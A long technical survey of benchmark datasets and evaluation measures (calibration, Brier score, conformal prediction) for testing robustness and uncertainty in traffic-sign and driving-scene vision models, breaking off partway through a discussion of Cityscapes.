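# Benchmark datasets for testing robustness and uncertainty in safety-relevant vision models

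## What a test of robustness or uncertainty needs from a dataset

A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection of examples with known correct answers that researchers use to score and compare models. For vision models, the examples are images, usually labeled by hand. These models read traffic signs, mark out the road and pedestrians in street scenes, look for disease in photographs of the eye and locate runways for aircraft, so a wrong answer can injure someone. Most of the datasets were built to measure average accuracy on good images, which gives little information about how a model handles rain, darkness, a dirty lens or an object missing from the training data.

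In heavy rain, a car's vision model might misclassify a stop sign as "speed limit 60" and assign that answer a probability of 98%. The high probability would give the rest of the car's software no indication that the answer could be wrong. If the model assigned the same answer a probability of 40%, the car could slow down or wait for a closer view.

The kind of mistake also matters. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) includes a severity table in which misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is level 2, meaning it may lead to serious accidents, while misreading it as "go right" is level 0, meaning it poses no safety risk. The level 0 rating is debatable, since a car that turns without stopping can also hit someone. Plain accuracy counts both errors equally. For this reason, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty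 Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, define uncertainty as the probability of one specific failure, which must be specified before the probability can be interpreted. They use the simplest failure, which is that the model's predicted class is not the true class.

### Three questions about a model

A robustness test measures whether a model stays accurate on degraded images or under conditions that differ from those in training. An uncertainty test measures whether the model's stated uncertainty matches its errors.

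Anything that makes an image harder to read is a quality deficit: rain, fog, motion blur, a steamed-up lens. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The two overlap, since rain that never occurs in the training images is both, but shift can also occur in perfectly sharp pictures. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a textbook, separates three forms:

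- **Feature shift:** the inputs look different, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs.
- **Label shift:** the inputs look the same but the likely answers change. A cough that once suggested a cold suggested something else during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- **Concept shift:** the meaning of a label changes with time or region.

Deciding what counts as a shift requires a statement of where the model is supposed to work. Groß and colleagues call this the target application scope. Theirs is a roadworthy passenger car driving in Germany at various times and in various weather.

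An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. This pattern does not hold for all large networks. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models and found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch.

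Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as when a distant sign covers only a few pixels or two annotators disagree about a label. More training images do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a model trained on 100 dogs and one cat has high uncertainty about cats until it is trained on more of them.

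One way to tell the sources apart is to train several networks and compare their outputs. Suppose two networks each give 50% to "speed limit 30" and 50% to "speed limit 80". They agree that the image is ambiguous, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose one network is certain of 30 and the other is certain of 80. The average is again 50/50, but this time the uncertainty lies in the disagreement and is epistemic. The usual formula captures the difference through entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

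epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

In the example, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the networks that agree and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for those that disagree. Real networks separate the two less cleanly. Valdenegro-Toro warns that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are not valid outside the training data, because the model learned them from that data.

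### What the dataset has to supply

What counts as an error depends on the task. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard tasks. Image classification assigns one label to a whole image. Object detection draws a box around each object of interest and names its class. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or building, to every pixel.

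For any of these tasks, a study of uncertainty needs three separate sets of images. Developers fit the model on the training set. They then fit or correct the uncertainty estimates on the calibration set, which the model has not seen, because error rates on the training images would be lower than on new ones. They use the test set only for scoring.

**Representative images.** A model's overall error rate on a test set predicts failures on the road only if the set's mixture of conditions resembles the target application scope. For example, if a model misreads 2% of traffic signs photographed in clear weather and 30% of those photographed in rain, its overall error rate is 7.6% on a test set of 800 clear images and 200 rainy ones, but 16% if half of the images show rain. A test with equal numbers of images at each strength of rain or blur can still show how fast accuracy falls, but not how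 often the model will fail in use.

The calibration set also has to match the conditions of use. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by one number fitted on the calibration set. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, a temperature fitted on clean images did not reduce the calibration error on images with added cloud, which was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. The correction that works best on familiar images may not work best on others. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on medical images from the original source and again on images from other sources, and for most of the models tested on eye photographs the two rankings were almost unrelated or negatively related. Artificial corruptions are only a partial substitute for real shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that most studies of calibration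 under shift used corruptions made by software, and that their results may not hold for real shifts.

A dataset needs **labels for the conditions** in which each image was taken. In the test above, a record of the weather lets a researcher see that rain accounts for 60 of the 76 errors, instead of only the overall error rate of 7.6%. Labels for time of day, place, camera and distance are useful in the same way. Many image collections have none of this information, including the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the main dataset for traffic signs.

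A test needs independent examples, but many datasets take their images from video, where one frame resembles the next. A model that misreads a sign because of a dirty lens will probably misread it the same way a moment later. With 1,000 independent images, an error rate of 7.6% has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points (two standard errors). If the images are instead about 30 frames of each of 33 signs, and the model gets each sign either always right or always wrong, the margin is about 9 points. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) lists an earlier test set for small obstacles whose 491 images come from only two scenes.

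In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) took the simple precaution of using frames at least five seconds apart from videos of French railway lines. Groß and colleagues took another, keeping all frames of one physical sign in the same set so that no sign used in training reappeared in the test. Spacing frames out, however, discards the sequence of images that a moving camera delivers.

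**Unknown objects.** An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the classes it learned, leaving none for "something else". Valdenegro-Toro calls this the closed set assumption, that no classes exist beyond those in the dataset, and it is false on roads. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested a sign-recognition system on Indian roads, where it encountered several large blue boards of unfamiliar design. The classifier labelled two of them "direction" with confidence of 50% and 52%, low enough to raise suspicion. It gave the same label to a decorative roadside board with 89% confidence, far above the 60% at which the system fixes a label for the following frames.

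To test for this, a dataset needs objects of classes that are absent from training. Researchers can withhold some classes of an existing dataset or add images from another one, after removing any classes the two share. Objects similar to the known classes, such as that board, are harder to reject than entirely different ones, so the choice of objects determines how hard the test is. No dataset can include everything that might lie on a road, and Chan and colleagues caution that a score on their benchmark cannot certify a system for use.

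### Measures of accuracy and separation

For classification, accuracy is the share of correct answers. Detection and segmentation also need a measure of how well the predicted region matches the true one. This is usually intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Segmentation studies average the IoU over classes. Detection studies usually count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

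Other measures evaluate how well a score separates positives, which may be unknown objects or the model's own errors, from negatives. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (the share of positives flagged) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives flagged) across all score thresholds. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

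In the example of 1,000 signs, an estimator that assigns a 2% risk of error to clear images and 30% to rainy ones detects errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82. An estimator that assigns 10% and 11% gets the same score, because the measure depends only on how the images are ranked. It therefore cannot show whether the probabilities are right.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of positives, a single point on the ROC curve. It suits cases where a miss is dangerous and users need to know how many false alarms come with a high detection rate.

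Average precision is the area under a different curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) against recall (another name for the true positive rate). Detection studies average it over classes to get mean average precision, or mAP. Average precision is more informative when positives are rare. In the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, there are about 326 road pixels for each obstacle pixel. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% would have an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.94, which looks excellent. But at the threshold where it finds 95% of obstacle pixels, it would flag more than three road pixels for each obstacle pixel in the images, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle.

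One large object outweighs many small ones in a pixel count, so Chan and colleagues also count whole regions. They count an obstacle of any size as found if the predicted area overlaps it enough. They then combine the numbers of found, missed and falsely reported regions into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed errors. In the illustration that Guo and colleagues give, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. To measure this on a finite dataset, they sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

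ECE = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A calibration score depends on the number and boundaries of the groups into which predictions are sorted, and it is unstable on small test sets. These effects vary in size. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), increasing the number of groups from 20 to 50 did not change the ranking of methods, perhaps because segmentation gives a prediction for every pixel, so the groups contain many predictions.

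*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a more basic limit: a model that always outputs the overall rate has an ECE of zero. In the traffic-sign example, an estimator that assigned every image a 7.6% risk of error would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which images to distrust.

The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. G. W. Brier published it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and A. H. Murphy later split it into components. The derivation, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out, takes a few lines. Consider all images that receive the same stated risk p, and let q be the share of them on which the model errs. Their average squared difference is

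q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Now average over all groups, each weighted by its share w of the images, and let e be the overall error rate. The average of q(1 − q) equals e(1 − e) minus the weighted spread of the group error rates around e. This gives

Brier score = e(1 − e) − Σ w(q − e)² + Σ w(p − q)²

or, in the terms of Groß and colleagues, variance minus resolution plus unreliability. Variance depends only on how often the model errs, so no uncertainty estimator can change it. Resolution measures how well the estimator sorts images into groups with different error rates, and higher is better. Unreliability measures how far the stated risks lie from the observed ones. Groß and colleagues call the part of it that comes from understated risks overconfidence. They also report variance minus resolution as one number, unspecificity. (Other authors write "uncertainty" for variance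 and "reliability" for unreliability.)

With 1,000 signs and 76 errors, the variance is 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.07022. An estimator with access to the weather assigns an error probability of 2% to clear images and 30% to rainy ones. Its resolution is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.076)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.076)² = 0.01254, and its unreliability is zero. An estimator that assigns 2% to every image puts them all in a single group, so its resolution is zero, and its unreliability is (0.02 − 0.076)² = 0.00314.

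| Stated risk of error | Variance | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in clear weather, 30% in rain | 0.07022 | 0.01254 | 0 | 0.05768 |
| 7.6% for every image | 0.07022 | 0 | 0 | 0.07022 |
| 2% for every image | 0.07022 | 0 | 0.00314 | 0.07336 |

The constant 2% estimate exactly matches the model's error rate on the 800 clear images, but it is overconfident across all 1,000, where it implies 20 errors and the model makes 76. The entire shortfall comes from the 200 rain images, where it implies 4 errors and the model makes 60.

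The unreliability of 0.00314 makes this look minor because the formula groups images by stated risk, which mixes the rainy ones with the clear ones. Someone with weather labels can group them by weather instead. The squared gap is then zero for clear images and (0.02 − 0.30)² for rainy ones, which gives 0.2 × 0.0784 = 0.01568, the whole difference between the scores of 0.0734 and 0.0577. The labels both expose the fault and supply the information that an estimator needs to correct it. Uncertainty wrappers, separate components that estimate a model's risk of error from conditions such as rain, work on this principle.

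A low Brier score alone does not prove safety. When Groß and colleagues compared ways of combining uncertainty over successive images, one method had a better Brier score than a more cautious one but was far more overconfident.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers with a guarantee, instead of one answer with a probability. For a blurred sign, the set might be "speed limit 30 or speed limit 80". The user chooses a tolerated miss rate α, such as 10%, and the procedure guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − α (the coverage guarantee).

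The version that Andéol and colleagues use needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled images:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the model's output, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration image.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and α = 10%, this is the 900th smallest.
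4. For a new image, include every answer whose score does not exceed that value.

If the value is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. In detection, the same steps yield a margin to add around each predicted box so that it encloses the whole object. That guarantee applies only to objects that the detector found, so it does not cover a railway signal that the detector missed. A variant called conformal risk control replaces the strict condition with a softer one, such as requiring the output to cover a certain share of the object's pixels on average.

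The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model produces larger prediction sets. It requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Neighbouring video frames violate this requirement, as does calibrating on summer images for a car that drives in winter.

Even with suitable data, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all images. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) notes that coverage can be better than promised on easy inputs and much worse on hard ones. In the traffic-sign example, 97% coverage in clear weather and 62% in rain average out to 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same failure for subgroups in general. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains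 that an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. A developer can still get a guarantee for each kind of weather by running the procedure separately on clear and rainy calibration images, if the dataset records the weather and has enough images of each kind.

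## Traffic-sign datasets built to measure accuracy, 2010–2013

Before 2011, most researchers tested their traffic-sign classifiers on private images. One group reported an accuracy of 94% on 23 classes of sign, another 92.4% on speed limits, and a third 95.5% on 193 classes of Spanish signs. Nobody could tell from these numbers which method was best. For the second and third results, it was also unclear whether pictures of the same physical sign appeared in both the training and the test set. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes GTSRB, a public dataset on which anyone could compare algorithms, as a response to this problem. Most of the choices behind the dataset follow from the aim of ranking algorithms fairly by accuracy.

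### From ten hours of video to 51,840 images

The team drove on various types of German road in March, October and November 2010 and recorded about ten hours of daytime video at 25 frames per second. From this video they labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. The images of one sign, taken as the car approaches and passes it, form a track. Each physical sign has only one track.

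The team then applied three rules:

1. Discard tracks with fewer than 30 images.
2. Discard classes with fewer than nine tracks.
3. From every track with more than 30 images, keep 30 at equal intervals.

This left 51,840 images in 43 classes. At 30 images per track, that makes 1,728 signs. (The released files contain one image fewer: *MicronNet* (2018), a paper on a compact sign classifier, gives 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.)

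The third rule corrects for the car's speed. Tracks ranged from about 5 to 250 images, and a car that passes a sign slowly records many nearly identical images of it. Without the rule, signs that cars tend to pass slowly, such as stop signs, yield signs and low speed limits, would have dominated the dataset. The team kept 30 images per track instead of one because a sign's appearance changes along the track. Distant signs cover few pixels, close ones are prone to motion blur, and the light, viewing angle and any obstructions change as the car approaches.

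The first two rules make the dataset less useful for testing robustness. At 25 frames per second, 30 images take 1.2 seconds, so the first rule probably removed signs that the camera saw only briefly, for instance because the car was fast or a truck blocked the view. A car's software has the fewest chances to correct a mistake on these signs. Together, the rules also removed 27 of the 70 classes. Those rare signs would have made good unknown objects, since the same camera filmed them on the same roads.

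Each remaining image is a cutout from a 1360 × 1024-pixel video frame. It contains one sign, which measures between 15 × 15 and 222 × 193 pixels, and a margin of 10% (at least 5 pixels) around it. Edge-based algorithms need this margin to detect the sign's outline against the background. The annotations give the sign's exact position within the cutout.

### The split by track and the shuffled test set

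The team divided the images at random into a training set (50%), a test set for the online round of a competition in 2011 (25%) and a test set for the final (25%), with the same mixture of classes in each. After the online round, the first test set became additional training data. All images of one physical sign went into the same part to keep the parts statistically independent. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well by matching test images to near-copies in the training set. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) took a similar precaution with a later Slovenian dataset, grouping all images taken within 50 metres of each other and assigning each group to one set.

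The training images remain in order, grouped by track. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, their paper on the online round, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues explain that some algorithms can exploit this order as "privileged information", which is available in training but not in use. They shuffled the test images so that competitors could not work out the class of one image from others of the same track. For example, a distant, blurred "80" is easy to identify if the following frames show it clearly. Such clues would have undermined a contest between single-image classifiers, although a car's software receives the frames in order.

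### The competition and the human experiments

More than 20 teams entered the online round. The organizers initially set no limit on submissions, and a few teams submitted many results that apparently differed only in their parameter settings. Choosing settings by their test score fits a model to the test set, so during the round the organizers introduced a limit of ten submissions. They held the final at a conference and used unpublished images, partly because a team could have labelled the online test set by hand.

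For comparison, Stallkamp and colleagues measured how well people classified the same cutouts. In the first experiment, 32 people each classified 400 random images, so that every image in the final test set had one human answer. The screen showed each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast. Average accuracy was 98.84%. Some people may have received harder images than others, so in a second experiment eight people classified the same 500 images. The most accurate of them then classified the whole test set over several sessions and reached 99.22%.

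| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors in 12,630 images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of 25 neural networks (winner) | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best human | 99.22% | 99 |
| Average human | 98.84% | 147 |
| Single neural network using several image scales | 98.31% | 213 |
| Random forest (500 decision trees) | 96.14% | 488 |
| Linear classifier (organizers' baseline) | 95.68% | 546 |

(The paper on the online round prints 99.81% for human accuracy there, but ranks it below a network with 98.97%. It is probably a misprint for 98.81%.)

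Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) describe the winning system in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They trained five networks on the original images and five on each of four contrast-adjusted versions, then averaged the outputs of all 25. Researchers now call such a group of separately trained networks a deep ensemble.

Their paper also contains an early test of uncertainty on GTSRB. When they rejected the 1% of images with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 0.54% to 0.24%. Rejecting 6.67% removed 67 of the 68 errors, along with about 6% of the correct answers. Confidence therefore separated errors from correct answers well, but this does not show that the confidence values were calibrated. The thresholds (0.51 and 0.94) also came from the test results, so they might work less well on new images.

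### Why the problem looked solved

A machine had classified signs more accurately than the best human, and even a simple linear classifier got more than 95% right. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) reported 99.81%, or about 24 errors. Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* that one might regard sign classification as solved, provided the sign had already been located perfectly. *GLARE* (2022), a paper on signs in sun glare, points out that the same condition applies to later results of about 99.7%.

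In *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* (2012), Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund denied that classification was a solved problem and noted that a classifier is useless in a car without a detector. In *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild* (2016), Zhu, Liang and colleagues argued that the German data did not represent real tasks, in which a sign often covers less than 1% of the image. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhao, Qi and colleagues merged existing sign collections into a dataset of over a million images, but they still warn that high benchmark accuracy may not carry over to the road.

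The winner's lead over humans was also narrower than it looks. The human subjects had to read unfamiliar, often blurred cutouts without the context a driver has. Stallkamp and colleagues found the difference between the winner and the best human statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats each image as an independent example. The difference is about 30 images, the same number that a single physical sign contributes.

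A single "right of way" sign, a yellow diamond, caused more than 15% of the winning committee's errors. The committee misread about half of the images in that sign's track, the ones so overexposed that the yellow had mostly disappeared.

### How much 12,630 images can prove

At 30 images per track, the test set shows 12,630 / 30 = 421 physical signs. Suppose that a classifier misreads a share p of all signs. The chance that a random sample of 421 signs includes none of those is

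(1 − p)^421,

which falls to 5% at p = 0.0071. A classifier that read the whole test set without a mistake would therefore have shown, with 95% confidence, only that it misreads fewer than about 0.7% of signs. If the 12,630 images showed as many different signs, the same calculation would give 0.024%, a bound thirty times lower.

An error rate of 0.7% per sign is high for a car. The original recordings contained 2,416 signs in about ten hours, or roughly 240 an hour. At that frequency, a classifier with this error rate would misread between one and two signs per hour of driving. A perfect score on GTSRB could not rule out an error rate that high.

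The evidence for individual classes is much weaker. An average class has about ten signs in the test set, and a perfect score on ten signs is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. A class with the minimum of nine tracks has only two or three test signs, and a perfect score on three is compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

These figures count each sign as one example, which is the cautious extreme. If the errors on any two images of the same sign have a correlation of ρ, the 30 images of a track carry as much information about the error rate as

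30 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent images. That is 30 if the errors are unrelated, about 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1 if the classifier always gets a sign either entirely right or entirely wrong. The overexposed diamond, with half of its images misread, suggests that the truth lies somewhere in between. Measuring the correlation requires knowing which images belong to the same sign, and the shuffling removed exactly that information from the test set. For the same reason, the error count alone does not reveal how many signs the winner misread. Its 68 errors could come from as few as three signs or from more than fifty.

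Even the 0.7% bound applies only to signs like those in the test set, which were filmed with one type of camera in three months of one year.

### What GTSRB leaves out

Every GTSRB image contains a sign and little else, so the dataset cannot test whether a system overlooks signs or mistakes an advertisement for one. The annotations also make classification easier by supplying an accurate box around the sign. Two of the winner's errors occurred on images where an inaccurate box left the sign off-centre, although people read these images easily. A detector in a moving car will produce many imprecise boxes, so accuracy on GTSRB probably overstates a complete system's accuracy.

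According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, the annotations give the file name, the width and height of the image, the corners of the bounding box and, for training images, the class. They do not record weather, place or time. The weather varied during the recordings, so comparing images by weather requires labelling the rainy ones first.

Sign size is the one useful exception, because it roughly indicates distance. In tests by Stallkamp and colleagues, both people and algorithms did worst on the smallest images. The best human made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels, but the algorithms became less accurate again on the largest ones. Stallkamp and colleagues suspect that motion blur and ghost images, in which the sign appears twice, slightly shifted, caused this drop. But few images are this large, so one or two poorly classified tracks may also account for much of it.

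All the video was recorded in daytime, and it leaves out most of the year, including summer and December through February. A classifier could therefore get a near-perfect score and still fail on signs lit by headlights or half covered in snow.

**Tracks in the test set.** To test a method that combines successive images, researchers have to set aside some training tracks. This reduces the training data and makes the results hard to compare with those on the official test set.

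### Full scenes and other countries

After the 2011 competition, the Bochum group considered recognition of cropped signs reliable enough to move on to finding signs in whole images. Houben and colleagues built the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB) for this purpose. It contains 900 images with 1,206 signs. They recorded the images near Bochum in spring and autumn 2010, in daytime and at dusk, and in varied weather. They used 600 images for training and 300, with 360 signs, for testing.

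Existing datasets of full scenes consisted mostly of video from a single trip on one day, so the same signs and light recurred in frame after frame. To reduce this dependence between images in GTSDB, Houben and colleagues chose single frames in which almost every sign appears only once. The dataset therefore has more independent signs per image than GTSRB, but no tracks. Its annotations, on the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* page, again contain only the file name, box and class.

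In the GTSDB competition, 18 teams had to draw boxes around signs of three kinds: prohibitory, danger and mandatory. A box counted if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.6. Detectors did not have to distinguish signs of the same kind, such as speed limits of 30 and 80. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Three teams scored 100% on prohibitory signs, one on danger signs and one on mandatory signs. A standard detector that the organizers ran for comparison scored 91%, 46% and 45%, respectively. The perfect scores have the same weakness as those on GTSRB. Even if all 360 test signs had been of one kind, finding every one would show only that the miss rate was below about 0.8%.

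Other groups built datasets with different signs and more context. Møgelmose and colleagues released LISA because the public datasets contained hardly any American signs and were poorly suited to systems that track a sign through video. Such systems often accept a detection only if it recurs in several consecutive frames, which filters out chance errors. Zhu and colleagues cut the images of TT100K from Chinese street-view panoramas. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues built the dataset in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* from photographs that Mapillary users had uploaded from around the world.

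| Dataset | Region | Classes | Size | Full scene | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,840 images of 1,728 signs | No | Training set only |
| GTSDB | Germany, near Bochum | 43 (3 groups in the competition) | 900 images, 1,206 signs | Yes | No |
| BelgiumTS | Belgium | 108 | 8,851 labelled signs | Yes | Four videos |
| LISA | United States | 47 | 6,610 frames, 7,855 labelled signs | Yes | Video for every labelled sign |
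| TT100K | Five Chinese cities | 45 with at least 100 examples | 100,000 images, of which 10,000 show 30,000 signs | Yes | No video, but shots about 10 m apart |
| Mapillary | Worldwide | 400 | 105,830 images, about half fully labelled | Yes | No video, but extra views of some training signs |

The LISA figures come from UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page. The BelgiumTS counts come from Ertler and colleagues, and the description of its scenes and videos comes from Møgelmose and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues list BelgiumTS with 62 classes and 7,125 examples, perhaps because they counted a separate version with cropped signs. Published comparisons disagree on other datasets too. Ertler and colleagues list 39,210 signs for GTSRB, which is roughly the training set alone. They also list TT100K as showing each sign only once, although Zhu and colleagues describe using successive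 views of a sign to identify it when one view was blurred or partly blocked. The Mapillary dataset grew from 47,547 partly labelled images in an earlier version of its paper, *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), to 53,377 in the final version.

Full scenes made the task much harder. On TT100K, Zhu and colleagues trained a general-purpose detector, Fast R-CNN, to find and classify signs. It found 86% of signs larger than 96 pixels but only 24% of those up to 32 pixels, a size at which drivers can already read many signs. Their own network, designed for small objects, found 88% of the large signs and 87% of the small ones. GTSRB also includes small signs, but they are already cropped from their scenes, so it doesn't test whether a model can find them.

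The Mapillary dataset has the widest range of conditions. Ertler and colleagues set a share of images for each continent, from 10% for Africa to 20% each for Europe, Asia and North America, and sampled towns and countryside in every country. They also required a minimum distance between the fully labelled images to avoid repeating signs. Researchers can therefore test how models handle a shift from one region to another, at least for classes that occur in both.

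Some of the newer annotations are useful for studying uncertainty. LISA and Mapillary both mark partly covered signs. Mapillary also marks signs as "ambiguous" if annotators could not classify them because they were too small, too blurred or too heavily covered. A classifier should have low confidence on these images, so researchers can use the label to check its uncertainty estimates directly. Neither dataset's sign annotations include rain, fog or darkness. Researchers who needed such labels later used software to add these conditions to GTSRB images.

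## Street-scene images and driving video, from 2012

Driving datasets include the road, the other traffic, and the frames before and after each image, all of which a cropped sign image leaves out. To build them, teams mounted cameras on cars, filmed ordinary traffic and labelled the objects in full images. Many also used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

Labelling full scenes is expensive, so each team had to choose between many frames from a few drives and single frames from many drives. The first option keeps the frames in sequence, while the second covers more places and conditions.

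### Six datasets

KITTI, released in 2012, was recorded from a station wagon driven around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in September and October 2011. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report recording six hours of daytime traffic and publishing about a quarter of it. They drew 3D boxes around vehicles and people, tracked each object through its sequence and noted how much of it was hidden. They did not label traffic signs, and they left night, fog and rain for later recordings.

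Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced Cityscapes in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. The dataset has a class label for almost every pixel but only one finely labelled frame per clip.

For *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 100,000 videos from tens of thousands of drivers in the United States. They labelled the frame at the tenth second of each video and tagged it with the weather, the type of scene and the time of day. About as many videos show night as day. They also tracked objects in 2,000 of the videos, but only people and vehicles.

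For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) selected 1,000 "interesting" scenes from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. Rain appears in 19.4% of the labelled frames and night in 11.6%. Because the team favoured busy intersections, construction sites and dangerous situations, a model's error rate on nuScenes does not estimate its error rate on an ordinary drive.

The Waymo Open Dataset, from the self-driving car company Waymo, has the densest labels. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Every object keeps the same ID throughout a scene. Signs have boxes in the lidar data but not in the camera images, and their type is not labeled.

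Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) built the *Zenseact Open Dataset* mainly from single images selected to cover as many places and conditions as possible. It has 446,000 labelled traffic signs in 156 classes.

| Dataset | Place and time | Size | Labels | Weather and time of day | Labels over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, autumn 2011 | About 1.5 hours published | 3D boxes, 8 classes | Daytime only; exact times, no weather labels | Throughout each sequence |
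| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German, spring to autumn (published 2016) | 5,000 finely and 20,000 roughly labelled images | Pixels, 30 classes | Good weather only; temperature and position | One frame per 30-frame clip |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions (published 2018) | 100,000 videos of 40 s | Boxes, 10 classes; 10,000 images with pixel labels | Labels for both | One frame per video; 2,000 videos at 5 frames per second |
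| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore (published 2019) | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 3D boxes, 23 classes | Includes rain and night; written description of each scene | 2 frames per second |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View (published 2019) | 1,150 scenes of 20 s | Boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs | Day, night or dawn; includes rain | 10 frames per second |
| Zenseact | 14 European countries, over two years (published 2023) | 100,000 single images, 1,473 sequences of 20 s, 29 longer drives | Boxes, lanes, road surface, 156 sign classes | Weather, height of the sun, place and road type | Single images and the middle frame of each sequence |

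Long labelled sequences contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. Waymo's scenes have about 200 labelled frames each, 230,000 in total. If a model's errors on the frames of one scene have a correlation of 0.5, then under the formula used above for GTSRB tracks, 200 frames are equivalent to about two independent images, and the whole dataset to about 2,300. Zenseact's single images also cover a larger area, with 705 km² lying within 75 metres of the car, compared with 76 km² for Waymo and 5 km² for nuScenes.

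None of the six datasets provides everything needed to test sign recognition over time. Waymo's labels track signs through a scene but do not distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign. BDD100K has weather labels and labelled sequences, but the sequences do not track signs. Zenseact provides sign types and conditions but labels only one frame per sequence, so researchers later had to extract their own sign sequences from its recordings.

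### Cityscapes as a worked case

Many later tests reuse Cityscapes' images, its classes or models trained on it, so they inherit its design decisions. Cordts and colleagues recorded video in 50 cities over several months. They avoided heavy rain and snow because they thought these conditions required specialized methods and datasets. They chose 5,000 clips from 27 of the cities, each with 30 frames filmed at 17 frames per second, and labelled the 20th frame of every clip.

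Labelling and checking one image took more than an hour and a half on average. At that rate, labelling all 30 frames of every clip separately would have taken at least 225,000 hours. For the other 23 cities, the team spent less than seven minutes per image on rough outlines, which serve only as extra training data.

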